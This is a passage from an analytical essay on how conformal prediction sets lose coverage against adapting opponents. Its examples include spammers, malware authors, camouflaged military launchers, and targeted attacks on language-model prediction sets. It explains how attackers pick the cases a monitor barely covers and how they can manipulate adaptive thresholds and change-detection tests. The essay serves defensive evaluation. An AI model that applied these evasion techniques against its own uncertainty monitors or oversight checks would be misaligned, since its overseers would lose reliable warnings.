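Csillag and colleagues experimented on numerical tables. In three of the data sets, the simulated agents were students who wanted to avoid being predicted to drop out, spammers who wanted to get past a filter, and sellers who wanted to look likely to make a sale. The agents altered their records to get the prediction they wanted, with a penalty that grew with the size of the change. The researchers used an ordinary classifier and one retrained repeatedly on altered records. In the table, a case counts as covered only if the prediction set contains the true label under every listed response.

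| Data | Classifier | Standard coverage | Coverage with worst-response calibration | Extra labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Ordinary | 57% | 90% | 1.08 |
| Students | Retrained | 76% | 91% | 0.52 |
| Spam | Ordinary | 15% | 91% | 1.06 |
| Spam | Retrained | 40% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Sellers | Ordinary | 44% | 89% | 0.14 |
| Sellers | Retrained | 64% | 89% | 0.08 |

Retraining improved the standard method's coverage but never brought it near 90%. On another data set, which records how often people share news articles, the standard method's coverage was 6% with either model. Coverage with worst-response calibration was between 87% and 92% throughout.

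The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated agents used the same list of responses that the researchers used for calibration. As with a random split of one archive, coverage near 90% confirms only that the method works as proved. The standard method's low figures depend on how clever the simulated agents were. A simulated spammer, for example, could change a message's numerical features whether or not any real message would have those values.

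The extra labels also make the prediction sets less useful. The spam data have only two labels, so an increase of 1.06 labels probably means that most sets contained both. A set with both labels doesn't separate spam from ordinary mail, which is the correct result if spammers can make their messages look like ordinary mail. The retrained classifier was harder to fool and needed far fewer extra labels.

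### When the opponent tries harder than expected

In another experiment, the agents improved their records in steps, each time considering two random changes and taking the better one. The number of steps represented their effort. Csillag and colleagues calibrated for one number of steps and tested with others.

Coverage held when the agents made less effort than assumed and generally fell below 90% when they made more. The exception was a calibration that assumed so much effort that further steps hardly changed anything. Coverage then held even against agents who went well beyond the assumed effort. A crew that has already covered the whole hull gains little from a third net, so listing complete netting protects against most of what netting can do. It does not protect against a crew that switches from nets to decoys.

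Csillag and colleagues also added random noise to the responses, so that they no longer matched the list. Coverage stayed roughly intact when the mismatch was small but failed when it was large. The retrained classifier had looked better in every other test, but it was less robust here because it relied more on the list being right. A user who prepares a model thoroughly for nets may therefore be worse off against something else.

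### How late labels help the opponent

Without a usable list, the user has to wait for labeled examples of the new pattern and then recalibrate. How much coverage this restores depends on how quickly the labels arrive relative to how long the opponent keeps to one pattern.

Suppose a new camouflage pattern lowers coverage from 90% to 60%. Labels arrive after two weeks, the user recalibrates, and coverage returns to 90%. If the opponent changes its pattern every four weeks, coverage is 60% for half of each cycle and 90% for the other half, so it averages 75%. If the opponent changes its pattern every two weeks, the labels arrive just as the pattern goes out of use, and coverage stays at 60%. In general, if labels take d days and a pattern lasts T days, where T is at least d, average coverage is 90% minus 30 × d/T percentage points.

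Everything so far would be the same for drift on a four-week schedule. The two cases differ when the user gets labels faster. The table compares drift that occurs every four weeks, whatever the user does, with an opponent who needs two weeks to find a new pattern once the old one stops working.

| Delay before labels arrive | Change every four weeks | Change two weeks after coverage recovers |
|---|---|---|
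| 14 days | 75% | 75% |
| 7 days | 82.5% | 80% |
| 3 days | 87% | 85% |

Faster labels help in both columns, but less against the opponent who reacts, because each quick repair prompts the next change sooner. With a delay of three days, that opponent changes its pattern every 17 days instead of every 28. Each extra change uses resources, so faster labels may still wear the opponent down, which these averages don't show. RAND estimated that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, which puts real armies within the range of the table.

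The opponent can also choose when to fight. If it saves each new pattern for the first days of an attack, the relevant coverage is 60%, regardless of the monthly average.

### Attacking a chosen few

An opponent can sharply reduce coverage on the cases it targets while the overall average falls much less. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested prediction sets for language models answering multiple-choice questions. They calibrated the sets for 90% coverage under normal conditions, then simulated an attacker who interfered with 10% of the questions. On the questions the attacker chose, coverage fell from 92.2% to 51.9%. Overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%, because losing about 40 points on a tenth of the questions lowers the average by about 4 points.

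Much of the loss in coverage came from the attacker's choice of questions. When the attacker instead interfered with a random 10%, coverage on those questions fell by 14.3 points. An attacker gains most from questions whose correct answers the prediction sets only just include. Hu and Su calibrated on ordinary questions, and they point out that an attacker can change its interference after seeing any new estimate the defender makes. The defender then has no fixed field distribution towards which to weight the calibration examples.

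If the chosen 10% were all the launchers, overall coverage of 86% would hide that the sets missed nearly half of them.

### Methods that adjust after every case

Some versions of conformal prediction do not require exchangeability. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the permitted error rate after each case based on whether the prediction set contained the true label.

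With a 90% target and a step size of 0.01, the permitted miss rate rises by 0.001 after every hit and falls by 0.009 after every miss, so nine hits cancel one miss. Once the rate falls below zero, the sets contain every label on the list and can't miss, provided the true label is on it. Starting from 0.10, the rate can therefore never fall by more than 0.109, which limits the misses to 10% of the cases plus about 11, or at most 110 of the first 1,000. The argument assumes nothing about where the cases come from, so it holds even against an opponent who knows the current threshold.

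That guarantee is strong, but it requires the user to learn each target's true label before the next target appears. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) addresses the case where labels arrive late and the method has to update on old outcomes. If 50 targets appear each day and labels take two weeks, the user issues 700 sets before learning the outcome of the first. If coverage falls to 60%, 280 of those sets miss, instead of the 70 expected at 90% coverage. By the time the method raises its threshold to compensate, the opponent may have changed tactics, so the longer sets may no longer help.

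Even with immediate labels, the guarantee applies only to average coverage over time. If coverage is 92% for fifty weeks and 40% for two, it averages exactly 90% over the year, and the opponent can choose which two weeks have the low coverage.

The opponent can also raise the permitted error rate before it attacks. Suppose it first shows the user 400 easily recognised vehicles in a row. Every set contains the true label, so the rate climbs from 0.10 to 0.50 and the sets get very short. The opponent then sends well-camouflaged vehicles, and up to 56 sets in a row can miss the true label before the rate falls below zero. Coverage across all 456 cases is still 88%, which is within the guarantee. A larger step size would shorten the run of misses, but a few hits or misses would then change the length of the sets much more, and the opponent would need fewer easy vehicles to lower the threshold.

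### Opponents who have never seen the model

The experiments on students and spammers assume agents who can look up the classifier's score for any change they consider. Real crews can't, and in the Norwegian tests even computed patterns mostly failed against networks they weren't designed for. This is good reason to expect crews to respond more slowly and clumsily than the simulated agents do.

But crews can learn from their losses. Suppose an army tries two ways of covering its launchers, on 20 vehicles each, and loses 10 vehicles from one group and 4 from the other. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14. That is enough for a commander to choose the better cover without knowing that a classifier exists. If the army keeps doing this, the field distribution will depend on the threshold, just as it would if the army had stolen the software.

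The opponent knows what each of its own vehicles is and quickly finds out which ones were attacked, while the user may wait weeks to learn what a target was. But the opponent's evidence is noisy, and it could easily draw the wrong lesson from 20 vehicles. A launcher may survive only because no missile was available, and the opponent can't tell from its losses whether a program or a human analyst identified the target.

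Hu and Su's results also suggest that an attacker needs little access to choose its targets well. An attacker who could see how confident the system was lowered coverage on its chosen questions by 40 points. One who saw only the prediction sets, without any scores, lowered it by 37.9 points, and one who never used the system and picked the questions with a different model of similar quality lowered it by 36.4. The military equivalent would be an army that trains its own classifier on pictures of its own vehicles and notes which ones the classifier barely recognises. These results come from language models answering questions, so they don't settle whether a different classifier would find the same vehicles difficult.

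## Whether the loss of coverage can be noticed in the field

An army that tries several covers for its launchers soon learns which ones work. The side running the classifier then has to find out whether its prediction sets still contain the true label at the intended rate, usually with thousands of field inputs and only a handful of labels. Unlabelled inputs can show that the inputs have changed, but coverage depends on the true labels, so they can't show whether it has fallen without further assumptions.

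### A running bet against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale checks, one case at a time, whether new cases are still exchangeable with old ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains it as a gambler who starts with capital of 1 and bets that exchangeability is false.

1. Score the new case and rank it among all the cases so far. Its conformal p-value is the share of scores at least as large as its own. A case that fits worse than 95% of the others gets a p-value of about 0.05.
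2. If the cases are exchangeable and the test breaks ties at random, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. No betting strategy then gains on average.
3. Before each p-value arrives, the gambler bets on it. A bet on low values, for example, multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p, which is a gain if p is below 0.5 and a loss if it is above.
4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches 1/δ. If the cases are exchangeable, the probability that this ever happens is at most δ, however long the test runs. For a 1% risk of a false alarm, the alarm level is 100.

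The gambler may use only the p-values to place bets. *Betting on Moments* (2026) points out that if the capital had to be a fair game for someone who sees the full data, it would always stay at 1.

Whether the test needs labels depends on the score. Suppose the user knows the true labels and uses the same score as for the prediction sets. A set with a 90% target misses the true label when that label's p-value is 0.1 or less, so if coverage falls to 72%, the share of p-values in that range rises from 10% to 28%. If the other p-values stay evenly spread, the bet on low values grows by nearly 4% per case and typically reaches 100 after about 120 cases.

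That assumes the gambler still has a capital of 1 when the change comes. While nothing changes, the same bet typically loses about 4% per case, leaving about 0.01 after 100 cases. Winning that back doubles the wait to about 240 cases. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) also uses the CUSUM procedure, which compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value. Its guarantee is weaker because a false alarm will eventually come, although with an alarm level of 10,000 the average wait for one is at least 10,000 cases, or 200 days at 50 targets a day.

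Vovk and colleagues tested these procedures by training models to predict quality grades on 1,000 white wines, calibrating on 1,000 more and then switching to red. With an alarm level of 100, a score that ignored the grades and measured only the distance to the nearest training wine raised the alarm after a median of 29 red wines. The median was 70 for a random forest's signed prediction error and 222 for the absolute size of that error. Prediction intervals are commonly built from the absolute error, so the score that would determine coverage was one of the slower ones to detect the switch.

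In some runs the capital eventually stopped growing, because the red wines had joined the pool of earlier cases and no longer looked unusual. An opponent who introduces a new cover gradually could benefit from the same effect.

Dong, Bresson and Boström (2025), in *Detect Adversarial Examples with Exchangeability Martingale*, apply the method to adversarial perturbation. Their score uses a network's internal representation of each image and needs no labels. They report that it efficiently detects images altered by PGD and two other standard attacks under various settings. Those attacks usually target only the classifier's output. An attacker who knew about the test could also try to keep the internal representation ordinary, which would make the altered images harder to detect.

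### Why an alarm doesn't mean lost coverage

An alarm is evidence that exchangeability has failed, but coverage may not have dropped. New paint can trigger an input-only test at once even if the classifier relies on hull shape. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose patients become younger. Its sepsis model does well on young patients, so nobody needs to act, but a standard test martingale can still raise an alarm.

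An alarm also does not identify what changed. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) notes that these tests may react to either a new class mix or a change in what each class looks like. A new class mix calls for reweighting the old calibration examples, while a change in what the classes look like requires new ones.

Prinster and colleagues run two tests side by side. One uses only inputs. The other uses labels and reweights the old data to allow for a mild change in the mix of inputs. If only the second test raises an alarm, the likely cause is that the same inputs now have different labels.

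The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence of good coverage. The launchers hidden in bus bodies left the distribution of pictures unchanged, so no test on the pictures alone could detect them better than chance. An unlucky calibration set can leave coverage at 85% even when exchangeability holds, and a test of exchangeability then has no violation to detect. The documentation of MAPIE, an open-source library for conformal prediction, states that no single test can detect every violation and recommends running several complementary ones. Doing so raises the risk of a false alarm, to as much as 3% for three tests that each have an alarm level of 100.

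### Larger sets as an onboard warning

A satellite or drone could also monitor the size of its own prediction sets. *Onboard Out-of-Calibration Detection of Deep Learning Models using Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharjee and Jung, 2024), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes this. The experiments used satellite images with ten land-use classes, APS with a 90% coverage target, and three kinds of sensor noise at five strengths. The table shows the average number of labels per set under Gaussian noise.

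| Network | No noise | Weakest noise | Strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.08 | 3.22 | 6.39 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.98 | 1.21 | 1.74 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

ResNet50's prediction sets grew noticeably as the images got worse, while those of InceptionV3 and DenseNet161 barely grew because the models stayed confident. Bhattacharjee and Jung conclude that a user who wants set size to warn of lost coverage should prefer an uncertain model to an overconfident one. They don't tabulate coverage, so their results can't show how much of it had been lost when the sets began to grow. Their figures for MobileNetV2 with 95% and 80% targets match those for InceptionV3 almost to the third decimal place, which looks like a copying error.

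Noise is a favourable test for monitoring set size because it tends to make a classifier less sure. On drawings, some transformers' prediction sets shrank while coverage fell, and a disguise that leaves the classifier confident wouldn't enlarge the sets either. Monitoring set size onboard could help spot a failing camera but probably wouldn't catch a deceptive opponent.

Other researchers try to estimate performance from unlabelled data. In *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift with Conformal Prediction*, Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) averaged the softmax probabilities inside the prediction sets to predict a model's accuracy at a new hospital or on a new scanner. Across their data sets, the two versions of the estimate were off by 1 to 33 percentage points, or by 1 to 20 after temperature scaling. These are errors in estimating accuracy, but a coverage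 estimate with a 20-point error couldn't distinguish 90% coverage from 70%.

In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on field inputs labelled by the classifier itself. Their lower bound on coverage holds only if the appearance of each class has changed by a bounded amount. Correia and Louizos's main label-free bound averages the coverage gap over all targets from 0% to 100%, so it doesn't separately limit the gap at the 90% target the user relies on.

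### Counting hits on labelled cases

Once someone has confirmed the labels, the user can measure coverage directly by checking how many of the stored prediction sets contained the confirmed label. If 50 engagements have confirmed labels and the sets contained 38 of them, the measured coverage is 76%.

If coverage were still 90%, the expected number of covered cases out of 50 would be 45, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. The binomial probability of 38 or fewer would be 0.3%, which is strong evidence that coverage is below 90%. Its actual value is still quite uncertain, because the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 87%.

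The 0.3% is based on the threshold's coverage being exactly 90%. With the 99 calibration examples in the running example, that coverage varies from one calibration set to another, so 38 or fewer would occur about 1.5% of the time even if nothing had changed. The evidence that the opponent has adapted is therefore slightly weaker than the evidence that coverage is low.

Fifty cases are too few to reliably detect a modest loss of coverage. If the user raises an alarm when 40 or fewer of the 50 prediction sets contain the true label, the false alarm rate at 90% coverage is 2.5%, but the alarm goes off only about one time in five if true coverage has slipped to 85%. Confirming with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90% is harder still, because at least 49 of the 50 sets must contain the true label, and a system with exactly 90% coverage achieves that only 3% of the time. Even a result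 of 45 out of 50 is compatible with true coverage anywhere from 78% to 97%.

An auditor who repeats this test every week will sooner or later get a false alarm. Betting on misses avoids this problem. The auditor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 2.8 after each miss and by 0.8 after each hit. If coverage is 90% or more regardless of past results, the capital can't grow on average, since 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. After 38 hits and 12 misses the capital is about 48, which exceeds the alarm level of 20 for a 5% risk of a false alarm but not the level of 100 for a 1% risk. Unlike an alarm from an exchangeability test, an alarm here means that coverage has fallen short. Prinster and colleagues say that methods that track a model's errors directly tend to be slower than test martingales at detecting harmful shifts.

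Fifty engagements also provide little information about coverage for individual classes. If five of them were launchers, the prediction sets could have missed all five and still covered 45 of the 50 engagements. With three classes, the method of Han and colleagues needs 46 labels per class to give finite thresholds.

### Audited conformal prediction

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use "audit" in another sense, to mean a second model that predicts when the old classifier will be wrong. They mention fraud detection as a motivation, since fraudsters keep changing their tactics and labelling new cases is slow.

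1. Collect labelled examples from the current population and split them into two parts.
2. On one part, train the audit model to predict whether the classifier's top label is correct, using the input and signals such as the classifier's confidence.
3. Use its output to correct the classifier's probabilities. With two labels, if the audit model gives the top label a 60% chance of being right, the other label gets 40%.
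4. On the other part, compute nonconformity scores from the corrected probabilities and set the threshold as usual.

The method guarantees 90% marginal coverage under any shift, but only because its calibration examples come from the new population. Recalibrating the old classifier on the same labeled examples gives the same guarantee.

The audit model improves coverage of hard cases. Zhou and colleagues mixed tumour images, 90% from a familiar hospital and 10% from another, and used 200 to 2,000 labelled images. Every method reached 90% coverage overall, but ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on images where the classifier was unreliable. The audited versions did better on those images with prediction sets of similar size. A variant also guarantees coverage within groups defined by the audit model's output.

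Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a good audit model is hard to train on very few labels, particularly since the method needs half its data for calibration or a similar step. They leave shifts that evolve in real time to future work.

### Which targets get a label

Both the audit and the method it checks assume that the labelled cases represent all field cases. This is doubtful in war, because a label typically arrives after somebody has struck the target, photographed the wreck or captured the vehicle, which can take weeks and often never happens.

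Labelling only the targets that were struck also makes the classifier look better than it is. Suppose 100 launchers appear and the prediction sets include "launcher" for 60 of them. Operators strike only those 60 and later confirm 40 of them as launchers. The audited coverage for launchers is then 100%, although the true coverage is 60%. The other 40 launchers, which passed for trucks or buses, were not struck and so have no label. Operators can still find the opposite mistake, a strike on a decoy mistaken for a launcher, as long as the wreck is recognisable.

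Weighting the labelled cases can't correct for targets that had no chance of getting a label. The remedy is to choose objects at random from everything the sensor recorded, including those that looked harmless, and use reconnaissance to identify them. This takes drones and analysts away from other work. The analysts also need better evidence than the original picture, because a decoy that fooled the classifier may fool them too.

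### What malware detection has measured

Malware authors have been adapting to classifiers for years, and researchers can date the malware. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) introduced conformal evaluation for this setting. The classifier labels an app as malicious or benign, and the method computes a p-value, rather than a prediction set, to measure how well the app fits earlier apps with that label. If the p-value is below a threshold, the system rejects the decision and sets the app aside for an analyst.

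In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) criticise the original evaluation for simulating change by joining two different collections of apps, which made the change easier to detect. They used 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018, training and calibrating on the 2014 apps and testing month by month on those from the following four years. They measured F1, which combines the share of malware found with the share of malware verdicts that were right, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

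Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random in under a year. With rejection, two of the three versions kept F1 above 0.8 for two years on the apps they accepted. The table gives averages over all 48 months.

| Version | No rejection | Accepted apps |
|---|---|---|
| Single calibration split | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Ten folds, pooled p-values | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Ten folds, majority vote | 0.48 | 0.95 |

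Rejecting apps by the classifier's own probabilities instead of p-values gave scores of only 0.39 to 0.53. The system set aside about 26 apps a day, and Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day. Rejections rose each year. Rejections of malicious apps rose as the classifier got worse, while rejections of benign apps stayed fairly stable, which suggests that malware authors were the main source of change.

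Barbero and colleagues say that two of the versions rejected only apps that would have been misclassified. Their evidence is an F1 of zero on the rejected apps, which shows only that the classifier would have caught none of the rejected malware. The classifier might still have labelled the rejected benign apps correctly.

Two rival methods did worse. One used standard conformal prediction to limit errors, but it couldn't separate the apps it would classify correctly from those it would get wrong. Barbero and colleagues attribute this to the failure of exchangeability. The other kept updating itself on its own predicted labels. It held up for about 20 months and then deteriorated, because wrong labels made the model worse and the worse model produced more wrong labels. Recalibrating on labels from the classifier risks the same problem.

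These results are the best evidence that p-values can flag an adapting opponent's cases over several years. They don't measure coverage, and the conditions are easier than on a battlefield. An analyst can usually find out what a suspicious app does by running it in isolation, but no one can examine a vehicle that has driven away. F1 on accepted apps also excludes the ones set aside, and an army can't set aside a fifth of its targets without consequences.

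### What a test report could claim

An evaluator can't truthfully write "The system has 90% coverage," because that figure applies only to particular targets at a particular time. A supportable claim might read as follows, with invented figures.

> Between 2 and 20 March, six weeks after we set the threshold, we sampled 500 vehicles at random from all those that one type of drone recorded by day at 300 to 600 metres. Ground reports confirmed what each vehicle was. The coverage target was 90%, and the prediction sets contained the true label for 450 vehicles (90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 93%): 333 of 350 trucks, 106 of 125 tanks and 11 of 25 air-defence vehicles. We saw no nets or decoys. We did not test at night, in snow or on vehicle types missing from the list. This claim lapses on 30 April, or earlier if more than 10% of vehicles carry a new treatment or a labelled audit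 shows coverage below 90%.

The test images are dated later than the calibration set, so the figure doesn't come from a random split of one archive.

Readers can use the class counts to calculate coverage for a different mix of classes, as long as each class still looks the same. The counts also show that coverage for the most important class is very uncertain, since covering 11 out of 25 cases is compatible with true coverage from 24% to 65%.

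The 10% limit comes from the simple bound and suits a user who accepts 80% coverage. The 500 images give no such basis for the expiry date, which rests on a judgement about how quickly this opponent changes its methods. The report should name whoever made that judgement. RAND estimates that a countermeasure takes days to weeks, so even six weeks may be too long.
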